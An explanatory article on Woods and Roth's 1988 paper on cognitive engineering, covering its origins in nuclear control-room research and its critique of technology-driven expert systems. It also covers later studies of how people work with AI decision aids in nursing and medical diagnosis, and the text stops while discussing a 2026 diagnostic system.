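# Woods and Roth's "Cognitive Engineering: Human Problem Solving with Tools" (1988)

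## What is the article, and what prompted it?

*Cognitive Engineering: Human Problem Solving with Tools* is an article by the psychologists David D. Woods and Emilie M. Roth about a young field concerned with designing machines around the thinking people do at work. The journal *Human Factors* published it in August 1988 (volume 30, issue 4, pages 415–430). Woods and Roth define cognitive engineering as "an applied cognitive science" whose practitioners use cognitive psychology and neighboring disciplines to lay a foundation for the "principle-driven design of person-machine systems".

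Cognitive science is the study of how people perceive, remember, reason and decide. An applied cognitive science uses findings from that study for a practical purpose, in this case design. A person-machine system is a machine together with the people who run it, such as a reactor and its control room crew. Design is principle-driven when the designer can derive a choice from general knowledge of human thinking and the work, instead of copying the last product or waiting for users to complain.

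In a later encyclopedia entry, also titled *Cognitive Engineering*, Roth and Mumaw (1994) illustrated the choices involved with the example of a paper mill that wants to replace its operators' paper procedures with computer-based ones. They asked how the designer would know what information to include, how to structure the exchange between person and computer, and whether the finished system was usable. They conceded that these questions have no simple answers. Cognitive engineering is the attempt to find principles for answering them.

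The "related disciplines" of the definition are a real part of it. Wilson, Helton and Wiggins (2013), who quote the definition at the start of their own review, *Cognitive Engineering*, report that most researchers in the field also borrow from others, for example anthropology and sociology. Psychologists bring experiments and measurement; anthropologists and sociologists bring ways of studying people where they work. (The same reviewers doubt that the field was as new as its advocates supposed.)

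Woods and Roth say in the abstract that they aim to examine the fundamental features of cognitive engineering and review some of the major issues facing a field they call "nascent". These are the aims of a survey, and the abstract mentions no experiment. This account is based on the abstract, later descriptions of the article and Woods and Roth's other papers.

### Two psychologists at Westinghouse

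Woods earned his doctorate in cognitive psychology at Purdue University in 1979 and went straight to the Pittsburgh research and development center of Westinghouse, a maker of nuclear reactors. There he worked on control room interfaces for power plants. He left for Ohio State University in 1988, the year the article appeared. A biography in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* credits him with designing joint human-AI systems during the AI boom of the 1980s, studying cockpit automation in the 1990s, and first proposing resilience engineering, a field concerned with handling complexity safely.

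Roth's doctorate was also in cognitive psychology, from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to the committee biographies in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). She too worked at Westinghouse, and while there gave a seminar, *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, on a field study of nuclear plant operators. Roth noted that researchers commonly assumed watching a plant on an ordinary day was placid work, much like waiting for a rare signal. She and her colleagues examined what operators monitored for and how. Roth later ran her own small company, Roth Cognitive Engineering, and from 2012 to 2016 served on the National Academies committee that drew safety lessons from the Fukushima nuclear accident.

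Woods and Roth had both trained in the science of cognition and then worked for a company whose customers ran control rooms. This background helps explain a definition that spans psychology and engineering.

### Control rooms before and after Three Mile Island

Research on how operators think was under way well before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, traces the principles behind Woods's approach partly to European studies of human-machine systems in the decade before the accident. One of the main centers was Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where the engineer Jens Rasmussen worked. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* describes three kinds of evidence the group used. The researchers installed a prototype digital console in a nuclear research reactor and learned from its operation, observed professionals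 at work in electronic troubleshooting and in the control of a conventional power plant, and analyzed more than 645 reports of human error from the nuclear and aviation industries.

In the United States, Lockheed had also reviewed nuclear control rooms before the accident. Its investigators interviewed operators and trainers, observed operators, analyzed tasks and procedures, and studied records of past errors. They suggested many improvements and recommended a detailed set of standards for human factors, the study of how to fit equipment to its users.

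On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators struggled to understand what was happening inside the plant. A National Academies panel on nuclear safety research called the accident a "fundamental surprise", an event that makes people see that their beliefs do not fit reality. The panel concluded that research had to cover the larger organization around the operators as well as the interface they used.

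Official inquiries began with the control room. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), of the Essex Corporation, wrote a *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* for the federal government's special inquiry into the accident. A December 1979 review in the records of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that design, training, experience and emergency procedures may have directly influenced what the operators did and failed to do. It also quoted Essex's statement that "nuclear power plant procedures have not progressed out of the stone age". The NRC then planned detailed reviews of control rooms across the industry and hired Essex to draft the guidelines, which Essex based on evaluations of nine control rooms.

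Better lighting and better procedures do not by themselves explain how a crew arrives at a wrong diagnosis. At Risø, Erik Hollnagel, O. M. Pedersen and Rasmussen took up that question in 1981. They had event reports, interviews held after incidents, and recordings from simulators, and they wanted one framework for analyzing all of it. Sanderson sets out their procedure:

1. Collect the raw records of an event.
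2. Merge them, for example along a timeline, into a coherent account of what the operator did.
3. Redescribe that account in formal terms, such as general strategies for gathering information.
4. Compare many such cases and note the patterns that recur.
5. Remove the details of the particular setting, which leaves a "competence description" of what operators can do across a whole class of situations.

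In the 1981 report, this last description was the basis for predicting how people would perform with a new design. It illustrates well what a "principle" might be in principle-driven design, namely a general statement about how operators cope, drawn from cases and then tested on a new display or procedure. Sanderson says that Woods absorbed the model quickly and that he and Hollnagel described it for American readers in 1982.

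### A second problem solver in the room

The accident explains why people wanted this research, but the work was changing anyway. Woods, writing from a Westinghouse address, described two changes in his 1985 *AI Magazine* article, *Cognitive Technologies*.

Automation was the first development that prompted the article. Once machines controlled a process from moment to moment, operators needed less perceptual and motor skill to control it by hand and more cognitive skill to supervise it, which meant monitoring, planning, and managing faults. An operator who used to adjust a valve by hand now watches a controller adjust it and has to notice when the controller is getting it wrong.

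The other change came from AI. Programmers had learned to encode rules of thumb, which made it possible to automate some decisions as well as actions. The typical product was the expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to reach a diagnosis or recommendation. Woods observed that a person working with an expert system is dealing with another cognitive system, an artificial one. This raised questions that knowledge of dials and switches could not settle, such as what counts as useful advice from a machine, how designers should divide decisions between machine and person, and which combinations of the two work well.

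Woods wanted to answer them with "cognitive technologies," by which he meant techniques and concepts for identifying what a domain requires of problem solvers, improving their performance, and developing combined systems of people and machines. Three years later, he and Roth used the name "cognitive engineering" for a program with much the same purpose.

In the 1985 article, Woods also defines a cognitive system as one that is goal directed and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings "to monitor, plan, and modify its actions in the pursuit of goals". Such a system is data-driven, meaning that it responds to incoming evidence, as when an operator hears an alarm and checks a gauge. It is also concept-driven, meaning that it looks for evidence in the light of what it already believes, as when the operator suspects a leak and looks for the falling pressure it would cause. People meet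 this definition, and Woods thought that computing had greatly expanded the potential for artificial systems that would too.

A joint cognitive system is a single system made up of human and artificial cognitive systems. Woods took this idea from his earlier work with Hollnagel. He argued that a decision system is more than the sum of its human and machine parts because their organization is critical to how well the whole performs. If he is right, a designer cannot judge an expert system by testing the program alone.

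These definitions have loosened with time. In their original paper, Hollnagel and Woods included symbol manipulation among the features of a cognitive system, but the 1985 definition leaves it out. Sanderson reports that by 2005 they used "joint cognitive system" for any cognitive system combined with another one, or with an object or rule that it uses in its work. A nurse and her paper chart together qualify under the 2005 definition but not under the 1985 one, because a chart has no goals.

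### The article's predecessors

That original paper is *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles*, published in 1983 and reprinted in a journal in 1999. In its abstract, Hollnagel and Woods contrast their approach with traditional studies of man-machine systems, which dealt mainly with physical and physiological matters. They shifted the focus to cognition and made the person and machine together the unit of study. *Cognitive Systems Engineering at 40, Part I* (2023), an anniversary panel, treats the paper as arguably the start of the field.

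Rasmussen's book *Information Processing and Human-Machine Interaction*, subtitled *An Approach to Cognitive Engineering*, followed in 1986. Flach (2017), in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*, stresses that safety was Rasmussen's concern. As a control engineer, Rasmussen knew that automatic systems would eventually meet situations their designers had not foreseen, and that the human supervisors would then have to diagnose the problem and improvise. He wanted computers to present their results at the right step of the operator's reasoning and in a form that suited it. The designer must therefore predict which strategy the operator will choose. Rasmussen warned that if the prediction is wrong, the new support may leave the operator worse off than the old equipment did.

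The term "cognitive engineering" came from Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, who used it in a 1981 technical report and as the title of a 1986 chapter. Norman (1986) wrote that he had invented the term for an enterprise that was "neither Cognitive Psychology, nor Cognitive Science, nor Human Factors". He called it a type of applied cognitive science that tries to use scientific knowledge to design and build machines. His goals were to understand the principles of human action that matter for design and to devise systems that are pleasant to use, "even fun".

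In one of Norman's household examples, a person running a bath wants to control the total flow of water and its temperature, but the traditional pair of faucets controls the flow of hot water and the flow of cold. Total flow is the sum of the two, and temperature depends on their ratio, so anyone who wants warmer water at the same rate has to turn both faucets at once. A single-lever faucet solves most of the problem, because moving the lever in one direction sets the flow and moving it in the other sets the temperature.

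Norman's refrigerator was worse. It had one control labeled for the freezer and one for the fresh food, but the two interacted, and according to the instructions the owner had to wait 24 hours for the temperatures to settle. Norman suspected that a single cooling mechanism was behind both controls. Nothing on the appliance showed this, so the owner had no workable idea of what the controls did.

Norman generalized from such cases. People have goals in psychological terms, while machines have states and controls in physical terms. This difference creates two gaps. The "Gulf of Execution" runs from what a person wants to the actions the machine accepts, and the "Gulf of Evaluation" runs from the machine's state back to what the person wanted. A designer can narrow both by building controls and displays that match the user's needs. Otherwise the user has to cross them by planning and interpretation.

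Norman's analysis treats the person and the device as separate, with a gap between them to close. In cognitive systems engineering, Hollnagel and Woods instead treated the two as a single system and asked how well it did its work. Flach, drawing on a blog post by Hollnagel, explains the difference through two readings of the phrase "cognitive systems engineering". It can mean *cognitive* "systems engineering", which is ordinary systems engineering from a cognitive point of view, or the engineering of "cognitive systems". Hollnagel and Woods meant the second. They held that a man-machine system, regarded as a whole, "is definitely a cognitive system".

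The two lines of work developed in parallel. According to *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a later overview published by Taylor & Francis, Norman studied everyday tools and computers while nuclear researchers, including Rasmussen, Hollnagel and Woods, investigated the complexity of control rooms.

Woods and Roth's article belongs to both cognitive engineering and cognitive systems engineering. Its title uses Norman's term, and its opening definition is close to his wording. But Sanderson cites it as an early source for the cognitive systems triad of agents, artifacts and the external world, which is central to the Hollnagel and Woods approach. Woods and Roth do not seem to have kept the two terms separate, since in the same year they published a handbook chapter titled *Cognitive Systems Engineering*. Roth was still combining the two in the 1990s. She and Mumaw wrote, under the heading of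 cognitive engineering, that the basic unit of analysis is a cognitive system of human and machine agents in a work domain, and that the goal is systems that are easy to learn and use and that perform better. Wilson and colleagues find cognitive systems engineering hard to define partly because people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

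## How do agents, tools and the demands of a domain fit together?

The cognitive systems triad links agents, artifacts and the external world. It covers both the joint cognitive system and the surroundings in which that system works. Sanderson credits the triad to this article and to another 1988 paper, which Woods wrote alone.

Kirlik (2006), in *Cognitive Engineering: Toward a Workable Concept of Mind*, similarly describes the subject as the study of people, their task environment and the technology between the two. In a power plant, operators work almost entirely through that technology. They can't look into the reactor, so they infer its state from instruments.

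### The three elements

Agents are the people or machines that take part in solving a problem. In a plant's control room, they include the crew members and may include an automatic controller or an advisory program. Experienced operators have a general understanding of how the plant works, and during a disturbance they build a picture of what is happening. This picture can mislead them, because they tend to discount symptoms that do not fit it.

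Artifacts are the tools, such as displays, written procedures and programs. Even a simple tool affects the kind of mistake its user can make. Someone who carelessly sets an analog alarm clock wakes a few minutes early or late. A digital clock is more precise, but a user who confuses AM and PM will set the alarm 12 hours off.

During the Apollo 13 mission, the controller responsible for the spacecraft's oxygen supply was watching a screen full of numbers. The pressure in one tank peaked at 1,008 pounds per square inch, then fell to 19 within three seconds. Only two of the 54 changing numbers were abnormal, and the controller missed them. The team took 54 minutes to work out that there had been an explosion in the oxygen system. A graph of pressure over time would probably have made the spike and drop obvious.

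The demands come from the external world. A nuclear plant keeps changing while the crew diagnoses it, and the effect of a control action may take time to appear. Some situations also contain uncertainty that skill cannot remove. Kirlik points out that errors are inevitable in those situations, so researchers should ask how well people's judgments suit the environment on average rather than whether one decision turned out badly.

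According to Sanderson, Woods holds that researchers cannot study agents, artifacts and the world separately and then combine the results. One reason, which Kirlik quotes from the engineer Sheldon Baron, is that human behavior is too diverse to model until a situation constrains it, so a model of the behavior has to include a model of the situation.

Another reason is that changing one element alters what the others require. Richard Cook, Woods and colleagues observed this when cardiac anesthesiologists received a new patient-monitoring system, which replaced several single-purpose devices with one screen on which physicians could open windows and choose from menus. Physicians now had to remember how to find each display and clear away windows that covered other readings, and this work tended to fall in the busiest parts of an operation. They responded by keeping the windows in a fixed arrangement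 and dealing with the menus in quiet periods. In doing so, they gave up much of the flexibility that someone evaluating the screen by itself might have counted as a benefit.

### Getting lost in the emergency procedures

Elm and Woods described a related case in *Getting Lost* (1985). Designers had put nuclear plant emergency procedures on a computer, and users lost their place in the large network of displays.

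An emergency procedure is a set of steps that specialists work out in advance so that the crew does not have to invent a response during the emergency. The crew cannot simply work through the steps in order. Some steps apply continuously, so the crew must act on them whenever a certain condition arises, such as a pressure passing its limit. Others must be done after a set time. Many require the crew to switch to another procedure and then return. In some emergencies at boiling water reactors, crews working from paper could have up to 14 procedures in progress at once.

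The crew also has to keep judging whether the procedure suits the situation. In 1994 Roth and two colleagues studied crews from two utilities in simulated emergencies, with complications that made it hard to just follow the steps. The operators formed their own explanation of what the plant was doing and used it to check whether the procedure would achieve its purpose. When the procedure seemed to be failing, they took a different path through it. They therefore had to track both their place in the text and the course of the accident.

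Paper manuals are bulky, some flowcharts are as large as engineering drawings, and readers lose track when they follow cross-references. But a flowchart on a table at least stays in view. A computer screen shows only a small portion of the available displays, so the user has to remember where the others are and how to reach them. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, call retrieving information a secondary task, which operators of computer-based systems have to do to carry out their primary tasks of monitoring and controlling the plant.

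Moving a procedure to a computer can change the demands of the job even if the wording stays the same, because the crew now also has to keep track of its position in the network of displays.

Later proposals for computer-based procedures match features of the tool to particular demands:

| Demand | Difficulty on paper | Possible computer support |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a step whenever its condition arises | The reader overlooks the step | Monitor the plant and display the step when it applies |
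| Act after a set time | The crew forgets | Keep time and display the step when it comes due |
| Follow a reference and return | The reader loses the original place | Hold the place in each open procedure and mark finished steps |
| Choose the branch that fits the plant's condition | The reader wades through branches that do not apply | Show only the relevant branch |

The last of these is risky because an operator who sees only the selected branch cannot easily check the program's choice. The French utility EDF, which developed its own computerized procedures, advised designers to leave final decisions to the operators. It also wanted operators to be able to move freely through a procedure so that they could make up for gaps in it.

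A National Academies report suggested that computerized procedures might be the first of the new interfaces and decision aids to challenge the NRC and the industry. Still, the trouble Elm and Woods described is not inevitable. In a later study, researchers observed crews in a conventional control room with three additions: computer-based procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays. The new equipment supported the crews and reduced their workload during simulated disturbances. The researchers studied all three additions together, so their results do not isolate the effect of the procedures.

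### From records to principles and back

If agents, tools and the demands of a domain depend on one another, researchers cannot freely replace one with something more convenient. Sanderson concludes that data must come from qualified people who face the authentic demands of their work and use representative tools. Wilson and colleagues give the example of workers who rely on Post-it notes to remember things. A test that takes the notes away is unlikely to reveal much about how they do their jobs.

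Finding qualified people is hard because, as Wilson and colleagues warn, a professional reputation may reflect seniority or a talent for presentation instead of skill. They recommend checking skill with laboratory methods such as EXPERTise, a set of five tasks that tests how well people use the cues in their domain to make a diagnosis. Scores were fairly stable when people retook the test after six months, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.78. Researchers who prefer field studies may therefore still need a controlled test to choose whom to observe.

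Observations from one workplace do not automatically apply to another, so analysts build a general description from the records, as Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen did at Risø. Sanderson illustrates this with Xiao's 1994 study of how anesthesiologists prepare for operations. Every patient is different, and the monitors show only part of the patient's state.

Xiao first combined field notes and recordings into an account of how each anesthesiologist planned. Xiao then described the planning in the language of the job, in which anesthesiologists filled syringes beforehand and laid them out systematically. The next description gave the purposes of such preparations in more general terms, such as providing reminders and reducing workload. In the final description, Xiao left out the operating room and wrote that experienced practitioners simplify their later responses by anticipating situations,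 preparing mentally and reorganizing their workspace. Because this statement is not specific to anesthesiology, a researcher can test it on pilots or look for cases that contradict it.

Kirlik argues that a general account is worth the effort because, without one, researchers often cannot know under what conditions a successful solution will work again, and they have to solve each new problem largely from scratch. Kirlik adds that particular findings about people and technology go out of date quickly because the technology keeps changing.

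Vicente's 1991 experiment, by contrast, started with a theory and tested it. According to the theory, operators handle unforeseen disturbances better if they can reason from their knowledge of the system, and a display supports such reasoning best if its designer bases it on an abstraction hierarchy. This hierarchy describes a system at several levels, from the physical state of its parts up to the functions they serve. Vicente made two interfaces for controlling a thermodynamic process, only one of which followed these principles, and needed a task that would reveal any difference in performance. If operators had done no better with the interface that followed the principles, the result would have counted against the theory. Woods put the general idea into the title of a 1998 paper, "designs are hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration".

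The evidence for these displays, which researchers call ecological interfaces, is encouraging but limited. Wilson and colleagues report improvements over the best earlier designs, mostly on complex tasks, with no loss on simpler ones. But not everyone benefits, and the reviewers question how much empirical validation supports the reported successes.

Woods and Hollnagel recommended moving back and forth between particulars and concepts throughout a project. Analysts who attend only to particulars can get trapped in the details of one setting, while those who attend only to concepts may not discover that the concepts are wrong. Wilson and colleagues describe a U.S. Army project that moved from particulars to concepts and back. Researchers observed soldiers who were unusually good at detecting landmines, modeled the knowledge and skills they used, and designed new training from the models.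 Detection rates rose from 5% to 95%.

### Staged worlds

Field observers may wait a long time for the events that interest them most, because serious emergencies are rare. In 1985 Woods described a wider "observation problem" in psychology. Researchers want to control and repeat what they observe, study it in a realistic setting, and produce findings that are rich in theory and apply elsewhere, but each of these aims limits the others.

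Woods's response was the staged world, a simulation of a selected situation that preserves the important links between people, tools and demands. It lies between the field study, which leaves the work undisturbed, and what Woods called the "spartan" laboratory experiment, which removes most of the outside world to gain control. Sanderson stresses that these are points on a continuum. For instance, researchers can also put a prototype into a real workplace, and staged worlds differ in how much of the workplace they reproduce.

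Her main example is a 2013 study of paramedics by Smith, Woods and colleagues. The researchers wanted to know how experienced and less experienced paramedics adapt to unfamiliar problems. They developed two scenarios from actual cases with the help of experts, and other experts reviewed the results.

In the first scenario, a middle-aged man had chest pain that suggested a heart attack. He actually had a blocked artery in the lung, and the paramedic had to notice the signs and revise the first diagnosis. The second scenario involved two shooting victims. One had a head wound, was unresponsive and was slowly getting worse. The other had a chest wound and was responsive, but might deteriorate suddenly if air entering the chest reduced the flow of blood back to the heart. The paramedic had to recognize that the second patient was in more immediate danger and divide the care with a less qualified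 partner.

A computer simulated the patients, and a member of the research team played the partner. The researchers transcribed the recordings and went through them repeatedly. They began with a timeline of what each paramedic did and ended with patterns of reasoning typical of different levels of expertise.

This arrangement gave every participant the same difficult cases, which a researcher riding in an ambulance could not count on seeing. It also kept the parts of the job that made those cases difficult, including a misleading first impression and a partner who could do only some of the work.

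### Is it rigorous enough?

Wilson and colleagues raise a concern about cognitive systems engineering in general. Researchers eager to improve complete work systems may overlook the value of isolating components and testing them while controlling the relevant variables, and the result could resemble "haphazard tinkering". They add that the concern is "perhaps unwarranted".

Staged worlds make observations repeatable and let researchers compare groups on the same problem. But the paramedic study compared people who already differed in experience, which the researchers could not assign at random. Differences in reasoning might therefore also have come from training or from who stays in the profession. The study also did not test a new tool, so it could not show what effect one would have.

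To answer such questions, researchers have to vary something deliberately. Kirlik argues that they can do so without giving up realism. The studies in his book use field observation or interactive simulations modeled on real settings, and many add systematic changes, such as a new design, a training program or time pressure. Vicente took the same approach when he compared two interfaces. Researchers can therefore run a controlled experiment in a staged world, but they have to add the controls themselves.

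The researchers also decide in advance which features of the work are essential, and better controls would not help if they left out one that matters. Wilson and colleagues discuss vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals. During the Second World War, airborne radar observers began to miss signs of submarines after 30 minutes on watch, despite extensive training and strong motivation. Norman Mackworth began studying the problem systematically for Britain's Royal Air Force, and experiments since then have repeatedly found such declines. A staged emergency that starts with an alarm and ends 20 minutes later would not reveal such a decline.

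Researchers have learned something important about attention by isolating it, which is a good reason not to read Woods's claim about the triad of agents, tools and domain demands too strictly. However, they still need to study the work itself to find out where the result applies. The nuclear operators Roth studied did not just wait for a signal but had to choose what to monitor among far more readings than they could follow.

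Wilson and colleagues conclude that laboratory and field research complement each other. They also expect the difference between simulated and real settings to shrink as more work is done through a screen, as it is for operators of uncrewed vehicles.

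## What goes wrong when intelligent systems are designed from the technology outward?

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined a team that builds the best diagnostic program it can and only afterwards considers the person who will use it. The computerized procedures in *Getting Lost* had made readers lose their place, and this program would go further by giving its user a decision.

Technology-driven design, as Woods called it, starts from what a new technique can do and then looks for a use. In problem-driven design, the team first learns what makes people succeed or fail in a domain and then chooses technology to suit. Woods wrote in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context* (1994) that technology-driven design was still more typical. By then, many organizations in fields from spaceflight to nuclear power had struggled to turn AI research into systems that improved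 people's performance.

### The computer consultant

The program in the thought experiment is a "computer consultant". The user starts a session, and the program determines which data it needs and requests them. It then produces an answer or a list of possible answers ranked by likelihood. The user may be able to request an explanation, which is usually a justification of the answer. The user then accepts or overrides the answer. Woods left readers to judge how closely real expert systems resembled this one, but noted that some developers had built theirs this way and that commercial pressure favored building more of them.

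For example, a technician repairing a pump with such a program might enter a voltage when prompted, then a pressure, and eventually get an instruction to replace a relay. The technician does the measuring and the repair because the designers did not automate them. Woods describes this as designers using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. He cites earlier research in which leaving control of the interaction to the machine hurt both the users and the performance of the whole system.

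Users often declined to follow these programs, and some designers treated this as a separate problem of "user acceptance". One proposal was to bundle the program with conveniences such as electronic forms and standard reports. Another was to let physicians enter facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. Woods thought reluctant users were very often reacting to a real defect in how the designers had divided the work.

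The ranked list can also mislead users, because programs of the time often displayed confidence values as if the differences between them were meaningful, when the values were good only for putting the options in order. A user who sees 0.8 beside one fault and 0.4 beside another may conclude that the first is twice as likely. Even accurate probabilities would not be enough to decide what to do, since an unlikely fault may deserve attention first if it could destroy the plant.

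### Responsible without being in charge

The user is responsible for the outcome and can, in principle, overrule the program. Woods doubted that this authority would mean much in practice. If the penalty for a mistaken override is too high, the user may never override. Other users may reject everything and find reasons to call the program unreliable. He called this the responsibility-authority double bind. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid it because they hand over authority and responsibility together. The problem has persisted beyond expert systems. A recent nursing review, the *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, recommends that hospitals not hold nurses solely accountable for the limitations of AI.

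Woods borrowed an example from chip design. A program lays out an integrated circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer does not know why the program put the components where it did, so he has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

To override the machine well, a user must also recognize when its answer is wrong. Woods admitted that researchers knew very little about what makes people good at this. A user might notice that an answer looks odd for that type of problem, or remember that the program tends to fail in a certain situation. The user could also solve the problem independently and compare answers, but this makes the person a backup for the machine. Two identical pumps can fail for the same reason, and Woods asked whether a person who contributes something different might make the system more reliable than one who repeats the machine's work.

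Checking a program's diagnoses takes expertise, which people acquire by practicing. Someone who lets a program diagnose every fault gets less practice and may be less able to catch the program's mistakes later. Woods raised this as a question and had no measurements. But he had met commercial developers who had reasons to withhold explanations from users. Some feared that detailed explanations would help competitors copy the product. Others worried that users who learned too much about diagnosis would leave and start competing businesses.

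Woods and Roth's broadest objection is that a team that starts from the technology may be solving the wrong problem. When operators diagnose poorly, the designer has to find out which part of diagnosis is failing before deciding to build a machine that does it. Operators who fixate on an early explanation need help considering others, and a program that announces its own answer could either prompt them to consider more explanations or make them stop looking sooner. Operators who overlook important readings need help finding them. If the problem is that the workplace is dangerous, automating the decision may be the right solution, so design that starts from the problem can still end in full automation.

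### What a good adviser does

For a better model, Woods turned to studies by James Alty and Michael Coombs of people seeking help from university computing advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and gave a solution with little explanation of how he had reached it. The solution usually worked, but it often fixed only the immediate symptom of the user's underlying problem. In the successful meetings, the user, who understood the task, and the adviser, who understood the local computer system, shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

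This led Woods to define a consultant as a resource for the problem solver, like a member of staff. A good one can answer questions such as what a step would do, what side effects it would have and what must be in place first. Some researchers were already building programs, including one for physicians, that criticized the user's own plan. Others built graphic displays that showed how the parts of a problem affected one another. A pump technician using either kind of tool might propose shutting down the main pump and learn that the standby pump was out of service.

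The idea assumes that people and machines both have useful expertise. Woods thought this expertise was usually partial and overlapping, and that designers were almost always wrong to treat the user as incompetent.

Machines that act without waiting for approval need to show people what they are doing, why, and what they will do next. In studies of aviation and medicine, Woods found that people often could not tell these things about their automation. When practitioners noticed something abnormal, they first checked whether another person or machine had caused it. Poor feedback from the automation made this check harder and contributed to people being surprised by what it did.

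### Why a sensitive alarm can be poor evidence

Woods and the psychologist Robert Sorkin had also analyzed the problem mathematically. They modeled an automated monitor and a human operator as two decision makers in series. The monitor raises an alarm, and the operator combines it with other evidence to decide whether there is a fault.

Signal detection theory describes the monitor by its sensitivity, which is how well it separates faults from normal conditions, and its response criterion, which is how much evidence it requires before it sounds an alarm. Lowering the criterion catches more faults but also produces more false alarms, and it doesn't change the sensitivity.

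This example compares two settings of one monitor, assuming that 100 of every 10,000 cases are faults. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Woods.

| | 95% hits, 5% false alarms | 99% hits, 17% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 95 | 99 |
| Faults missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,683 |
| All alarms | 590 | 1,782 |
| Chance that an alarm means a fault | about 16% | about 5.6% |

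The last row is the number of detected faults divided by the number of all alarms. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the number of standard deviations between the monitor's typical readings for faults and for normal conditions. It is about 3.3 in both columns, so the monitor distinguishes faults from normal conditions equally well at either setting. But an alarm at the second setting is only about a third as likely to mean a fault as one at the first.

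The second setting misses one fault instead of five, so a designer who looks at the monitor alone may prefer it. But the person and machine together do much worse with that setting if the operator has time to investigate only 590 alarms and cannot tell which are more likely to be faults. At the first setting, the operator investigates every alarm and finds all 95 detected faults. At the second, the operator investigates a third of the alarms and finds about 33 faults.

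The second setting is, however, more reliable when the monitor gives no alarm. A fault is then present in about one case in 8,200, compared with one in 1,900 at the first setting. The better choice depends on how the operator responds to alarms and to their absence, which is why Woods wanted designers to treat a machine's output as evidence. He reported that performance in the model depended mainly on the monitor's criterion and on the operator's workload and monitoring strategy. The operator and machine together could do better or worse than the machine alone.

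### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Woods's standard for success was that the whole should outperform either of its parts. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, use the same standard and call it complementarity. If R is the quality of the result, complementarity requires

R(person and AI) > max[R(person), R(AI)].

This is demanding, because a team that beats the unaided person may still do worse than the AI alone.

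Forty years after asking how well people filter a machine's answers, Woods helped run an experiment to test this. He, Dane Morey and Mike Rayo summarized it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations pointing out relevant data, or with both. They did well if they were more concerned about patients who had emergencies than about those who did not.

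Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. If performance is measured as the gap in concern between emergency and non-emergency patients, a 100% drop means participants were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger drop means they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

Participants had easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so in principle participants and algorithm could each have made up for the other's errors. But participants followed the misleading predictions even on those cases. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers did not attribute the participants' behavior to laziness or deliberate delegation.

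The annotations did little to correct this, even when they contradicted the prediction. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Chen and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier research that explanations do not reliably help users judge when a system will fail.

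Annotations direct attention to evidence without giving an answer, which is close to the alternative Woods recommended in 1985. But annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, though weaker, so this kind of help can also mislead.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can fail to catch a machine's errors, but weaker evidence about how much harm this does in hospitals. Most participants were students working from records, and the effect on a ward would depend on how often the predictions were badly wrong. The researchers object to relying on averages, since many small gains can hide a rare disaster. They want organizations to test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and to report the results for each group separately.

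Organizations also can't find out whether a tool helps just by asking its users. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, but people's impressions of how much time they save still need to be checked against measured times.

A risk score can also save lives. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, an early warning system that produces hourly scores from the way nurses monitor their patients. Worried nurses check a patient more often and at different times, frequently before vital signs change much. Researchers tested the system in a trial that randomized groups instead of individual patients. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care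 of Hospitalized Patients*, it predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than usual methods, and 12% more patients left the hospital alive.

A randomized trial with patient outcomes is stronger evidence than ratings of old cases. CONCERN also fits Woods's account fairly well, because its designers started with something nurses were already good at and made it visible to the rest of the team. But the trial did not compare CONCERN with a score built from other data, so that approach may not be why it worked.

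### When the machine alone does much better

The results hardest to reconcile with Woods's position come from machines that far outperform the people they might advise. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*, along with Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and revise the diagnosis as results arrive.

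EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Much of this ability comes from the underlying models. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. On the emergency cases, the newer GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without Microsoft's system.

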